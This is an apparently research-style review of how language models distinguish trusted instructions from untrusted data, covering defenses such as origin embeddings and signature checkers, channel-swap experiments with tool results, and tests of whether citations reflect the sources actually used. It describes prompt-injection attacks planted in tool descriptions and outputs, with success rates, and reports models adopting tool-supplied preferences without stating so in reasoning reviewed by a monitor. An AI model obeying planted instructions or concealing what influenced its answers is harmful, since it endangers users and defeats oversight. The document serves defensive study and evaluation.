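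In a nearly ideal matched-pair experiment, Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with an unrelated instruction in the data and switched only that instruction's tokens to unrotated embeddings. The words and their order stayed the same, but the model followed the instruction almost twice as often. This is direct evidence that a model can use an origin signal that isn't in the text.

The protection was incomplete, though. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of instructions hidden in text, but only from 45% to 36% on another. On that second test, attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded slightly more often. All the tests were single exchanges. The rotation also distinguishes only instructions from data. The directory's address for Alice and a stranger's address for Alice would both be data, so an email agent couldn't use the rotation to choose between them.

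Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, use four origin labels, for the operator, the model's own output, the user together with other trusted content, and untrusted outside content. They add a learned embedding for each label and also change attention, the step in which the model decides how much each token draws on earlier ones. The score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ becomes

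$$\text{score}(i,j) = m(i,j) + B(r_i, r_j)$$

The first term, $m$, is the usual match between the content of the two tokens. The second, $B$, depends only on their origin labels, $r_i$ and $r_j$. Zhang and colleagues make $B$ strongly negative when the user's text or the model's own output would draw on untrusted content. A $B$ of $-5$, for example, would reduce the untrusted token's weight relative to the others to 0.7% of its value without $B$.

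In four models with up to about 8 billion parameters, trained with the origin components, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.05% of the time on three kinds of test that were absent from training. The same training without those components left rates as high as 17.8%. But when Zhang and colleagues set the attention penalty $B$ to zero in the finished models and kept the origin embeddings, success rates on those tests rose to between 12% and 98%, some of them higher than in the original models. The embeddings still labeled the untrusted text, but they weren't enough to make the models disregard it. Because the penalty was in place during training, training may never have required the models to learn what the labels meant.

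The penalty also applies to everything labeled untrusted, including legitimate search results. In the training examples and the matching test, the label covered only the planted instruction and left the surrounding document readable. A real host can record that a web page came from outside, but it usually can't identify which sentence an attacker added, so it would have to label the whole page untrusted and lose most of the content, or label it trusted and lose the protection. Zhang and colleagues tested general usefulness on open-ended requests, which doesn't measure how much the penalty hurts a model on tasks that need an outside document.

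*LTBD* (2026), a newer design, changes less of the model. It leaves all the original parameters unchanged and trains only four embeddings, for a pair of delimiters around the trusted instructions and another pair around external content. The delimiters mark the boundaries of a passage instead of labeling each token, so the method, like role markers, relies on outsiders being unable to write them.

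### Enforcing a rule about origin and tracking origin

A host can also enforce a rule about origin without giving the model any signal. Leong built a checker that runs outside the model. It verifies a record's signature before the record enters the prompt, and it checks each tool call before the tool runs against a permission with a limited scope, such as the files in one directory.

Leong ran 1,350 trials in a sandbox. The checker rejected the record in all 750 trials where it was forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. No files outside the permitted scope were deleted, despite 83 attempts.

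These are good results for the checker, but they don't measure whether the model tracks provenance, because the 750 trials ended before any model ran. The checks follow fixed rules, so Leong describes the result as a test that they work as designed. It doesn't estimate how the checker would fare against a determined attacker. A separate set of 473 attacks exposed one flaw in the implementation, which Leong fixed. Leong did not release the code with the October 2026 version of the paper, which also withdraws the first version's interpretation of its headline results.

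Filtering can make an agent seem much better at handling sources than its model is. In another experiment, Leong gave 37 models conversations containing unsigned instructions to delete files. On average, the models called the delete tool in 45.2% of trials. When a notice replaced the unsigned content before the same models could read it, the rate fell to 2.5%. A tester who measured only the complete system might conclude that the model had distinguished signed from unsigned content, when the host had done so.

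The checker also can't determine whether a permitted action is a good idea. In 42 trials, the request came through a party with a valid permission, and 31 of those trials ended with the deletion of files that the permission covered. The origin was authentic and the action was within scope, so the checker's rules gave no basis for blocking it. An email agent with permission to send contracts to any client could fail in the same way. If an old but properly signed record gave the wrong address, this kind of checker wouldn't stop the agent from sending Alice's contract to another client.

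For decisions within the permitted scope, the model still has to weigh its sources, and it can do that better if the host passes on what it has verified. If the host only writes "verified" next to the directory's address, the model again depends on a word that a stranger can type into a note. A protected marker or an origin embedding can convey the same information without that weakness, although experiments with both show that a model may need training before it relies on them. The extra trust that Kawada and Kellis measured for tool messages came from the transcript alone, without authentication.

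## Moving the same content between user messages and tool results

A channel-swap test measures how much of that extra trust comes from the channel itself by placing the same content in a user message in one run and in a tool result in another. The two runs usually differ in other ways too. Unlike an ordinary user message, a tool result follows a tool call, often arrives as structured data, and comes with a list of tools the model may use. Most of the effort in a channel-swap test goes into controlling for these differences, and for some models, controlling for just one changes the sign of the result.

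### What has to stay the same

The user message and the tool result should contain exactly the same text, as in a test of labels, even though a person might naturally write "I think it's 137" where a calculator returns only the number.

Both versions should offer the model the same tools. If the user-message version has no email tool, the model can only describe what it would send, and the scorer has to compare that description with an action in the other version.

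The content should also appear at the same point in the conversation. Conversation formats limit this, because a tool result has to follow its tool call. A partial solution is to include both a tool result and a text message in every run. In one version, the tool result gives Alice's address and the text message gives somebody else's. The other version swaps the two addresses, so the structure of the conversation stays the same.

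The same scoring rule should apply to both versions, including failed runs. On systems of linear equations, Kawada and Kellis found that Ministral-14B reached the output limit without finishing in 62.7% of runs when a suggested solution came from the user, and in 0.1% when it came from a tool. Discarding unfinished runs would remove most of the user-message runs and almost none of the tool-result runs, so the remaining runs would no longer be comparable.

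Finally, the comparison message has to affect the model's output. Almost any tool result will look authoritative next to a message that has no effect.

In the four studies described here, the researchers wrote the simulated tool results in advance. This let them put identical content in user messages and tool results, but no real calculator, mail server or search engine produced that content.

A model can be right to treat the same content differently depending on whether it comes from a user or a tool. It has reason to prefer a calculator's answer to a user's arithmetic, and to follow a user's instruction about email but not the same instruction in a tool result. A model that tracks provenance well should therefore favor the tool in some tests and the user in others.

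### Wrong answers from a calculator

Kawada and Kellis gave nine open-weight models arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, together with a wrong answer, such as 137 instead of 127. The wrong answer appeared either in a sentence from the user or as the result of a calculator call. The models had to reply with only a number.

All nine models adopted wrong answers more often when they came from the tool than from the user. The odds of adoption were about 3.4 times as high with the tool in Qwen3-4B and more than 100 times as high in Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen3-4B adopted around 90% of wrong answers overall, which left less room for the source to make a difference. The models also favored the tool on word problems.

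The tool's name, whether "calc", "python" or "math_eval", made little difference. The user's wording mattered more. Every model adopted the answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" it than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. When the user mentioned the calculator but doubted having typed the problem correctly, the rate was between the other two in eight of the nine models. A user can therefore make a model more likely to adopt an answer just by mentioning a calculator, which is the weakness of writable text that Kawada and Kellis's proof describes.

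They also measured how much the model's own view of the answer still counted once it had seen the wrong one. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to an answer before the message and $p$ the probability afterwards. Their model of the change is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{shown})}{p(\text{correct})} = w \cdot \log\frac{q(\text{shown})}{q(\text{correct})} + s$$

Here $s$ is how strongly the message pushes the model toward the answer it shows, and $w$ is the weight on the model's earlier preference. If $w$ is 1, the model adds the new evidence to its full earlier preference, and if $w$ is 0, the earlier preference has no effect.

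In every model, the weight was lower when the wrong answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44 across models) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Suppose a model initially gives the correct answer 100 times the probability of the wrong one. In Llama-3.3-70B, with weights of 0.85 for the user and 0.44 for the tool, that lead would shrink to about 50 to 1 after a user's message and 8 to 1 after a tool result, before counting the push. In Gemma-4-E4B, with weights of 0.60 and 0.00, it would shrink to about 16 to 1 after a user's message and disappear after a tool result.

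The push toward the supplied answer was also larger when it came from a tool, which may be reasonable, since under Bayes' rule an answer from a more reliable source should get a bigger push. But the weight on the earlier preference should stay at 1 whatever the source, because a calculator's reliability doesn't change what the model already had reason to believe. By that standard, the models put too little weight on their earlier preferences with both user messages and tool results, and the weight was lower with tool results.

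Llama-3.3-70B was more selective about tool results than the earlier Llama-3.1-70B, which is the same size, and seems to have checked them when the check was easy. The last digit of a product is easy to work out from the last digits of the numbers being multiplied, but exact division has no such shortcut. In Llama-3.3-70B, the gap in acceptance between tool results with the right last digit and those with the wrong one was 23 percentage points wider for products than for divisions. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was 6 points wider.

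The user and tool versions differed in more than the channel that carried the content. Only the tool version's system prompt told the model that it had a calculator, and only that version included a tool call. The user's sentence was also worded differently from the tool's output. The results therefore measure the combined effect of these differences and don't show how much of it came from the tool role.

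### A comparison message that the model ignored

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) used invented facts, so the model had no earlier answer to stick to. Claude Opus 5 had to report the color code of an item with a meaningless name, or abstain if the conversation didn't give it enough basis to choose one. In the first two studies, the user's opening message told the model to retrieve a particular record. Next came a prewritten tool result with that record, then a message in the assistant role. Either the tool result or the assistant message gave a wrong code for the item, and the other gave a code for a different item.

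| Study (August 2026) | Wrong code adopted from the tool result | Wrong code adopted from the comparison message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (August 9) | 14 of 24 | 0 of 22, earlier assistant message |
| 2 (August 13) | 7 of 24 | 0 of 24, earlier assistant message |
| 3 (August 14) | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60, text record in the user's turn |

After the first two studies, tool results seemed to have a clear advantage. Bronder had preregistered the second study to test whether the gap would recur, and it did (p = 0.0047), although the rate for tool results had halved in four days. Bronder couldn't determine why. The provider gives no exact version number for the model, so the model or its serving software could have changed. The drop could also be chance.

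The first study's comparison was weak because it didn't show that the model gave the tool channel any special weight. The model also gave no wrong codes in 24 trials where neither message mentioned the item, so the assistant message had no more effect than leaving the item out. The model abstained even when that message gave the right code. It could have ignored the message because it was an unsupported remark, while the tool result was the record the user had asked for.

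In the third study, Bronder replaced the assistant message with a competing record that the model had a reason to read. In the opening message, Bronder named two records and told the model to inspect both. The final turn contained the tool result, then the second record as ordinary text in the same format, then the question. Bronder again swapped which record contained the wrong code. When the wrong code was in the plain text, the model adopted it every time.

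The first two studies still show that Claude Opus 5 treated user messages and tool results differently, but the tool channel was evidently not necessary for the model to adopt the text. Presenting the text as a record that the task required was enough. The gap in the earlier studies could therefore reflect which message answered the user's request rather than the tool role.

The third study doesn't show that the channels are equal, either. The model adopted the claim from plain text 100% of the time, so putting it in a tool result could not have raised the rate. Anthropic's message format also requires a tool result to come before ordinary text in the same turn, so the text record was always closer to the question. To compare the channels properly, a tester would need a task on which the model adopts the claim only some of the time in both versions.

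The model had no evidence that any of the codes was wrong, so adopting one may have been a sensible way to complete the task. In a separate run, Bronder gave it a tool that checked the code and returned a result during the conversation. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code. Bronder also changed the instructions for that run, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tool alone.

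In the first study, the model adopted SABLE in 8 of 8 trials when it was the wrong code in the tool result, but AMBER in only 2 of 8, so anyone designing a similar test should rotate the values. Bronder also added ten fields to the tool result, one of which marked the record as unchecked. The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, and its correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The numbers are small and the fields changed together, but the warnings evidently didn't help the model separate good records from bad ones.

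### What the model's reasoning leaves out

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a comparison message that models clearly act on. They asked 15 open-weight models for their views on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also revealed the user's leaning, either in a short summary or through raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The same text appeared either in the user message or in a prewritten tool result.

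Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without this material. On average, the models' answers followed the user's preference in 58% of cases with a summary in the user message and 43% with raw material in a tool result. The rates for the other two combinations fell between these. Because no rate was close to 0% or 100%, a difference between channels could have been detected.

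The clearest difference was in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Gema and colleagues had another model judge whether this reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models stated the decision less often when the material came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B, although the OLMo figure is based on relatively few answers because that model seldom followed preferences from tool results.

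To account for this, the researchers also calculated how often a model followed the preference without saying so, as a share of all the cases:

$$\text{silent adoption} = \text{rate of following} \times (1 - \text{rate of saying so})$$

For example, if a model follows the preference half the time and 80% of those answers mention it, the silent adoption rate is 10%. If only half of them mention it, the rate is 25%. Silent adoption was higher for tool results in all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points. A tester who reads the reasoning to find out which source influenced an answer would therefore miss more of the influence from tools.

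Asking the models to attribute their information didn't reliably narrow the gap. A system prompt that told them to name each source and state how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because the models silently adopted content from user messages more often. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points in any model.

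The text was identical in the two channels, but only the tool version included a tool call. The judge may also have been worse at recognizing how models describe information from tools. A second judge model gave the same overall pattern, but it used the same written criteria, so it could have had the same problem. What these models reported was associated with the channel, but that doesn't establish that they misidentified the source, since a model can track where a preference came from without mentioning it.

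### Planted instructions with and without matched tools

An injection test plants an instruction in material that a model reads and measures how often the model obeys it. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, June 2026) adapts this into a channel-swap test with 98 cases and ten open-weight models. Each case contains an instruction to do something unauthorized and an excuse for doing it. Both appear in the user message in one version and in the tool channel in the other.

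In 74 of the cases, "the tool channel" means the description of what a tool is for, which the model reads before calling any tools. In the other 24, it means a tool's output. The models chose their own tool calls, and the test software returned prewritten results.

Syed and Yasaei's asymmetry score is the rate at which a model obeys planted instructions in the tool channel minus the rate at which it obeys them in the user message. They calculated an uncontrolled score, which compares the tool channel with a conversation that has no tools, and a controlled score, for which the model has the same tools in both versions. The controlled score counts the model as obeying only if it makes the tool call that the instruction requires.

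GPT-OSS 120B obeyed 47.3% of the time in the tool channel and 12.2% of the time in a user message without tools, for a score of +35.0 points. In the control, where the user-message version had the same tools, the success rate there rose to 36.7% and the score shrank to +10.5. About 70% of the model's apparent preference for the tool channel therefore came from the difference in tools and scoring.

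| Model | Tool channel | User message, no tools | User message, same tools | Uncontrolled score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Marketed for agents* | | | | | |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.3% | 12.2% | 36.7% | +35.0 | +10.5 |
| GLM 4.6 | 37.1% | 16.4% | 35.4% | +20.7 | +1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 43.9% | 21.8% | 45.6% | +22.0 | −1.7 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 34.7% | 55.3% | 61.2% | −20.6 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 41.5% | 16.0% | 83.7% | +25.5 | −42.2 |
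| *General-purpose* | | | | | |
| Qwen3 235B | 59.2% | 62.2% | 85.7% | −3.1 | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.6% | 35.0% | 75.9% | +10.5 | −30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.3% | 55.9% | 74.6% | −16.6 | −35.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 55.1% | 79.3% | −15.0 | −39.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.2% | 62.2% | 73.1% | −37.1 | −48.0 |

Without the control, Qwen3 Next 80B and DeepSeek V3 appeared to trust the tool channel more than the user, but with it, both trusted the user far more. Qwen3 Next obeyed so rarely in the version without tools that almost any rate of obedience in the tool channel would have looked high by comparison.

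The models that developers advertise for agent use had a mean controlled score of −11.6 points, compared with −35.8 for the general-purpose models. Before the control, the means were +16.5 and −12.2. Syed and Yasaei treat this difference between the groups as their main result, and a regression on the individual runs supports it. But there are only ten models, and scores within the agent group vary widely. Three of its models scored near or above zero, while Qwen3 Next scored lower than four of the five general-purpose models. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five, 20 (8%) give a difference at least as large in either direction, so the difference between the groups could be a coincidence.

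A negative score is also not a failure. In one of the published examples, the user-message version reads as the user asking for their own email to be sent to a different address. A model has good reason to comply, or at least ask about it, but to ignore the same request in a tool's description. The general-purpose models obeyed the user's version more often than the agent models did, and the tool's version about as often, so by this measure they distinguished the channels more sharply.

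In the same example, the sentences differ between the two versions, and the user's version adds "please", although Syed and Yasaei describe the instruction and the excuse as identical in both. Some of the gap between the channels could therefore come from wording.

When the tools were available but no instruction was planted, the models never made the unauthorized call, so access to the tools alone did not lead them to make it. When the instruction moved to the system message, the agent models obeyed 49.7% of the time and the general-purpose models 56.5%, compared with about 41% for both groups in the tool channel. The system-message rates were lower than the 52.5% and 77.7% for a user message with the same tools, although the instruction hierarchy ranks system messages above user messages. This may be because the instruction in the system message conflicted with the user's request, whereas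 in the user-message version the user seemed to want both.

### Tool descriptions compared with tool outputs

In nine of the ten models, planted instructions succeeded more often in tool descriptions than in tool outputs. In descriptions, they succeeded 53.3% of the time in the agent models and 46.0% in the general-purpose models. In outputs, they succeeded 6.7% and 16.7% of the time, respectively. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat a tool's description as instructions and its output as data.

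That would be a reasonable habit, because a description is supposed to tell the model how to use a tool. But the two sets of rates come from different cases. The output cases have their own instructions, some with obvious markers and others disguised as notes or postscripts. Readers can use the published counts to check how well each set of instructions worked when planted in a user message with the same tools.

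| Models and location | Success in the tool channel | Success in a user message, same tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent models, descriptions | 53.3% | 60.4% | −7.1 |
| Agent models, outputs | 6.7% | 26.1% | −19.4 |
| General-purpose models, descriptions | 46.0% | 90.1% | −44.0 |
| General-purpose models, outputs | 16.7% | 43.3% | −26.7 |

The output cases were much less effective even in user messages, so a large part of the contrast comes from the cases themselves. In the agent models, placing the text in an output still reduced obedience more than placing it in a description did, which fits Syed and Yasaei's conclusion. In the general-purpose models, the reduction in percentage points was larger for descriptions. A cleaner test would place the same instruction in a description, an output and a user message.

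The user-message version of the output cases quotes the planted text as part of something the user wants help with, such as an email to summarize. The user hasn't issued the instruction in that text, so the correct response is to ignore it whether it appears in a user message or a tool result. The agent models still obeyed it in 26.1% of runs when it was in a user message, which suggests that they sometimes fail to distinguish the user's own words from text the user quotes.

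### Why a low injection success rate does not show tracking

Developers often report injection success rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. A low rate benefits people who deploy the model, but a model can achieve one without tracking where text came from.

A model that ignores instructions planted in tool outputs may refuse suspicious instructions wherever they appear. In Syed and Yasaei's tool-output cases, GLM 4.6 obeyed none of the planted instructions in 72 runs. But it obeyed only 5 of 72 when the same text was in a user message, so the channel can account for a difference of at most 7 percentage points. Qwen3 Next 80B obeyed 14 of 72 in tool outputs and 50 of 72 in user messages. GLM 4.6 would rank far ahead by injection rate, but Qwen3 Next provides much stronger evidence of treating the channels differently.

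The success rate also depends on how persuasive the instructions are. Syed and Yasaei ran the same ten models on 379 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions based on real tool servers. Success ranged from 1.8% to 20.8% on MCPTox, compared with 16% to 73% on their own tool-description cases. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 1.8% on MCPTox and 43.3% on their cases. The models ranked in a similar order on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but with only ten models the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.87.

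Sometimes the model has no chance to obey a planted instruction. It may lack a tool that could carry out the instruction, or never call the tool whose output contains it. Host software may also remove the instruction before the model reads it, as in Leong's filtering experiment. A tester should therefore confirm that the planted text reached the model and that the model could have acted on it. Running the same text in a user message, with the same tools, helps to check whether the model could act on it.

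A model that ignores everything in tool outputs, including useful facts, would also get a perfect score on injection tests. Pairing each planted instruction with a fact the task requires would expose this. For example, if the directory's output contains both Alice's address and a command to forward her contract elsewhere, the agent should use the address and ignore the command. An agent could pass this test just by separating commands from facts, so the test wouldn't show whether it would choose the directory's address over one supplied by a stranger.

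## Testing retrieval: which document, or the model's own training

An email agent has to look up Alice's address because its training data probably didn't include it. For many other questions, the model has already learned an answer, so a search gives it a second possible source. A test of retrieval has to show whether the answer came from training or from retrieved text and, if it came from retrieved text, which document it came from and whether the model cites that document.

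### When training and a document agree

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had held the job since March, and the prompt gave the date as August 8, 2026. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered that Chriss still was, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

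Luna could have relied on the article's entry in the search results, or it could have learned about Chriss in training and added the citation afterwards. The reply would look the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which source Luna used. This is also true of correct answers, which nobody has a reason to investigate.

A tester can make a document disagree with the model's training by editing it to give a false answer. If the model repeats the false answer, the document must have influenced it. But this only shows how the model handles a conflict, and it may behave differently when the document agrees with what it learned in training. Testers can avoid this problem by using facts that the training data couldn't contain.

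Walters and colleagues used 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, such as footballers' clubs and the text of drug labels. Without search, Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly, so it could guess some of the changes. With its normal web search, it answered 93.5% of open questions correctly, not counting those where it abstained. Most of those correct answers must have depended on the search.

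Luna and six open-weight configurations also received the same ten saved search results for each question. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when a model opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. The models decided whether to open pages, so differences between the questions could explain part of this gap. In a more direct comparison using 50 claims about sports, Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 outdated claims when it had to find the right page in the results, and none when the page was already in the prompt.

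An outdated answer doesn't prove that the model relied on training, because search results can be outdated too. The same ambiguity affects an experiment by Walters and colleagues, who tracked how three models' preferences changed from layer to layer. When qwen3-8b failed, the player's new club ranked higher at first, and the old club overtook it in the final layers. But the prompt also named the old club, so we can't tell whether the old club's name came from training or from the prompt.

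### Reading the source from the model's internal state

Two identical answers may come from different computations. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for such differences in the attention heads of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attention heads are the components that carry out attention in parallel. The researchers compared each head's contribution when the model took a false answer from a document and when it answered correctly without a document.

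They called the 100 heads that most favored the document "in-context heads" and the 100 that most favored memory "parametric heads", after the parameters that store what a model learned in training. In Llama 3.1, switching off 100 heads of the relevant type reduced performance by 44 to 69%. The division wasn't clean, because switching off in-context heads, some of which process the question, also hurt answers from memory.

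Kahardipraja and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. It used the heads that copy text from documents, and it separated copied answers from recalled ones with an AUC of 94 to 98%. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random copied answer above a random recalled one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe also located the copied word in 84 to 97% of cases. The researchers trained it on documents with false answers, so these results come from cases where the document conflicts with what the model learned in training.

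Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflict by building examples in which only one source could supply the answer. They prepared each example as follows:

1. They chose a name from a Wikipedia passage.
2. They asked the model for the name in three ways without showing it the passage. If any attempt succeeded, they classed the name as known.
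3. If the name was known, they deleted every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it.
4. If the name was unknown, they left it in the passage and deleted a different name, so the model had to read it.
5. They had the model complete a sentence with the name, and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Brink and colleagues scored their probes with macro-F1, which weights performance on recalled and read answers equally and has a maximum of 1. A linear probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 on the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 on the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain part of the result but not most of it.

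Without retraining, the probe was at least 94% accurate on two other sets of questions. But every question in one set came with a passage that the model had to read, and none in the other set did, so a rule that only checked for a passage would have scored 100% on both.

Brink and colleagues tested for that shortcut by pairing facts the model knew with irrelevant passages. The probe still classed 92% of the answers as recalled, so it was not just detecting whether a passage was present. But when the irrelevant passage contained the exact words of the answer, the probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex version's fell to 0.541, close to chance. In the training examples, the answer appeared in the prompt only when the correct label was "read", so the probe may have partly learned to detect whether the answer was visible.

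When both sources could supply the answer, the probe classed 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues had no independent record of which source the model used in those cases, so they couldn't check this figure.

The model made more errors when the probe indicated that it had used the wrong source. The error rate rose by up to about 70% when the model apparently relied on an irrelevant passage instead of its memory, and by about 30% when it apparently relied on memory instead of a relevant passage. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 10% would rise to as much as about 17% in the first case and about 13% in the second. This doesn't show that using the wrong source caused the errors, and many answers were wrong even when the source was right.

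Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied the harder case in which a document and the model's memory may agree. They asked models to continue a passage, once with the full passage in the prompt and once without it, then compared the hidden states. At each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$s_\ell = \left(h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}\right) \cdot v_\ell$$

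Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at the last token, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which the differences varied most across 100 calibration examples. The score $s_\ell$ measures how far the passage moved the hidden state in that direction. A classifier then used the scores from 10 to 23 layers to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

Across nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods that used only the probability of the passage's text scored 0.55 to 0.60. Adding measures of how the output changed made almost no difference, so nearly all of the signal was internal.

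The classifier predicts whether a model saw a passage in training, not whether an answer came from memory. A model can read a familiar passage in its prompt without recalling any of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their method doesn't certify the source of any single answer.

The "seen" and "unseen" labels are also doubtful. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. The models came out years later, so they may have trained on both groups. The groups also differ in age, and *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that dates and word choice alone separate them in this benchmark, WikiMIA, better than the best earlier methods that used a model. Yu and colleagues showed that most of their signal remained when they matched passages by topic, but this didn't match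 them by date.

On another benchmark, MIMIR, the AUC was 0.49 to 0.55, about chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the seen and unseen texts coming from different collections. That is a weak explanation, because such a difference should usually make the two groups easier to separate. They also report different AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B on the same task, 0.778 in the main results and 0.957 in later comparisons. To validate the method as a test of source use, they would need examples in which they controlled which source the model used.

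### Which document influenced the answer

To find out which document mattered, a tester can apply Liao and colleagues' removal test to one document at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, describe a version called leave-one-out attribution. For a question $q$, a set of documents $R$ and an answer $a$, the influence of document $r_i$ is

$$I(r_i) = \log p(a \mid q, R) - \log p(a \mid q, R \setminus \{r_i\})$$

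A positive value means the document made the answer more probable. The method needs another run for every document and can miss influence when documents repeat each other. If two pages both give Alice's address, removing only one may change nothing, in which case both score zero. The tester has to remove both together to see that the answer depended on them.

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) record separately which documents a system retrieves, which it cites and which influence its output. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system retrieved ten documents per question and could cite two. It answered 53.53% of the questions correctly, and its citations scored 71.55% on average for matching the articles that the benchmark lists as support. The citation score doesn't show whether the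 model used those articles.

To measure influence, they removed a document, generated a new answer and calculated

$$\phi = 0.8\,\Delta_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{citations}}$$

Each $\Delta$ ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap between the old and new versions. With ten documents, the method takes eleven runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi switched it off for the full benchmark. They report its results for one example, which asked whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model cited the two right articles, but the method classed only one of them as influential, along with seven documents that the model hadn't cited.

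This example is weak evidence of a gap between citation and influence. The average influence score was 0.97 out of 1, so none of the ten documents can have scored below about 0.65. Removing even the documents classed as having little influence changed most of the output. Any edit may have changed the answer this much, and removing a clearly irrelevant document would help test this.

Search agents complicate this further, because a document can influence what the agent looks for next. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) gave an agent a Wikipedia search engine and ran it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. This gave 23,322 comparisons of the final answer, the quality of the next query and the number of turns.

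In one run, the agent needed the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful passage didn't give the party, but it named the governor, Linda Lingle, which gave the agent a name to search for next. Among the documents the agent read, 35.7% were like this. They helped the search overall, but showing a model only the question and one of them didn't improve its answer. A citation to the page with the party would be correct, but it would leave out a page the agent needed to find it.

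Removing documents can also show whether citations are informative. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) built an agent that searches a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other entities linked by their relationships. They tested it on 25 questions that the underlying model couldn't answer without searching. The agent visited about 12 entities per question and cited about two. It got 19 questions right at first, 9 after they removed the entities it had cited, and 21 after they removed the same number of randomly chosen uncited ones.

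The citations therefore tended to identify evidence the agent needed. With only the cited entities left in the graph, the agent answered 17 questions correctly. A variant that had to validate its evidence before answering fell from 20 correct answers to 7 under the same restriction, so its citations left out much of what it needed. With so few questions, small differences between these counts could be due to chance.

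### How matching words can produce a correct citation

A citation can be correct even if the cited document had no effect on the answer. A model might answer from its training, then find a passage with similar words and cite it. A reader who checks the passage will find that it supports the answer. Researchers call this post-rationalization.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily wording can change which document a model cites in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

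A program that simply cited the passage sharing the most words with the answer would have made the same switch. The original answer has seven distinctive words: Heath, Ledger, plays, Joker, Batman, Dark and Knight. The supporting sentence in the Ledger article contains four of them. The relevant sentence in the cartoon summary contains two, but the planted words bring its total to five. The program would therefore cite the right passage before the edit and the wrong one after it, even if a different model had written the answer.

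Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9 to 15% of the model's citations moved to the passage with the planted words, compared with 3% for questions based on other web pages. A citation counted as moved only if the model didn't cite that passage for the claim without the planted words, so the edit caused the change. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct final answers, did no better. Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages.

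The experiment shows that citations can follow superficial wording, but it doesn't prove that the model added the original citation after producing its answer. The planted words became part of the prompt, so the model could have used them in its second answer. A tester could remove the cited passage to find out whether the answer depended on it.

Layout can also affect which source a model cites. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent search the live web, then saved the conversations and changed one feature at a time. They chose pairs of pages that supported the same fact and had a model rewrite one page as either continuous prose or structured text with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average. When they regenerated some answers without changing anything, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite the page were different.

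### A procedure for testing live retrieval

Each of these experiments has part of what a stricter test would need. Walters and colleagues used deployed search and facts that changed after training, but they varied how the model received the evidence rather than which source it came from. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues removed documents during real searches, but their questions came from a public benchmark based on Wikipedia, so the model might have already known some of the answers.

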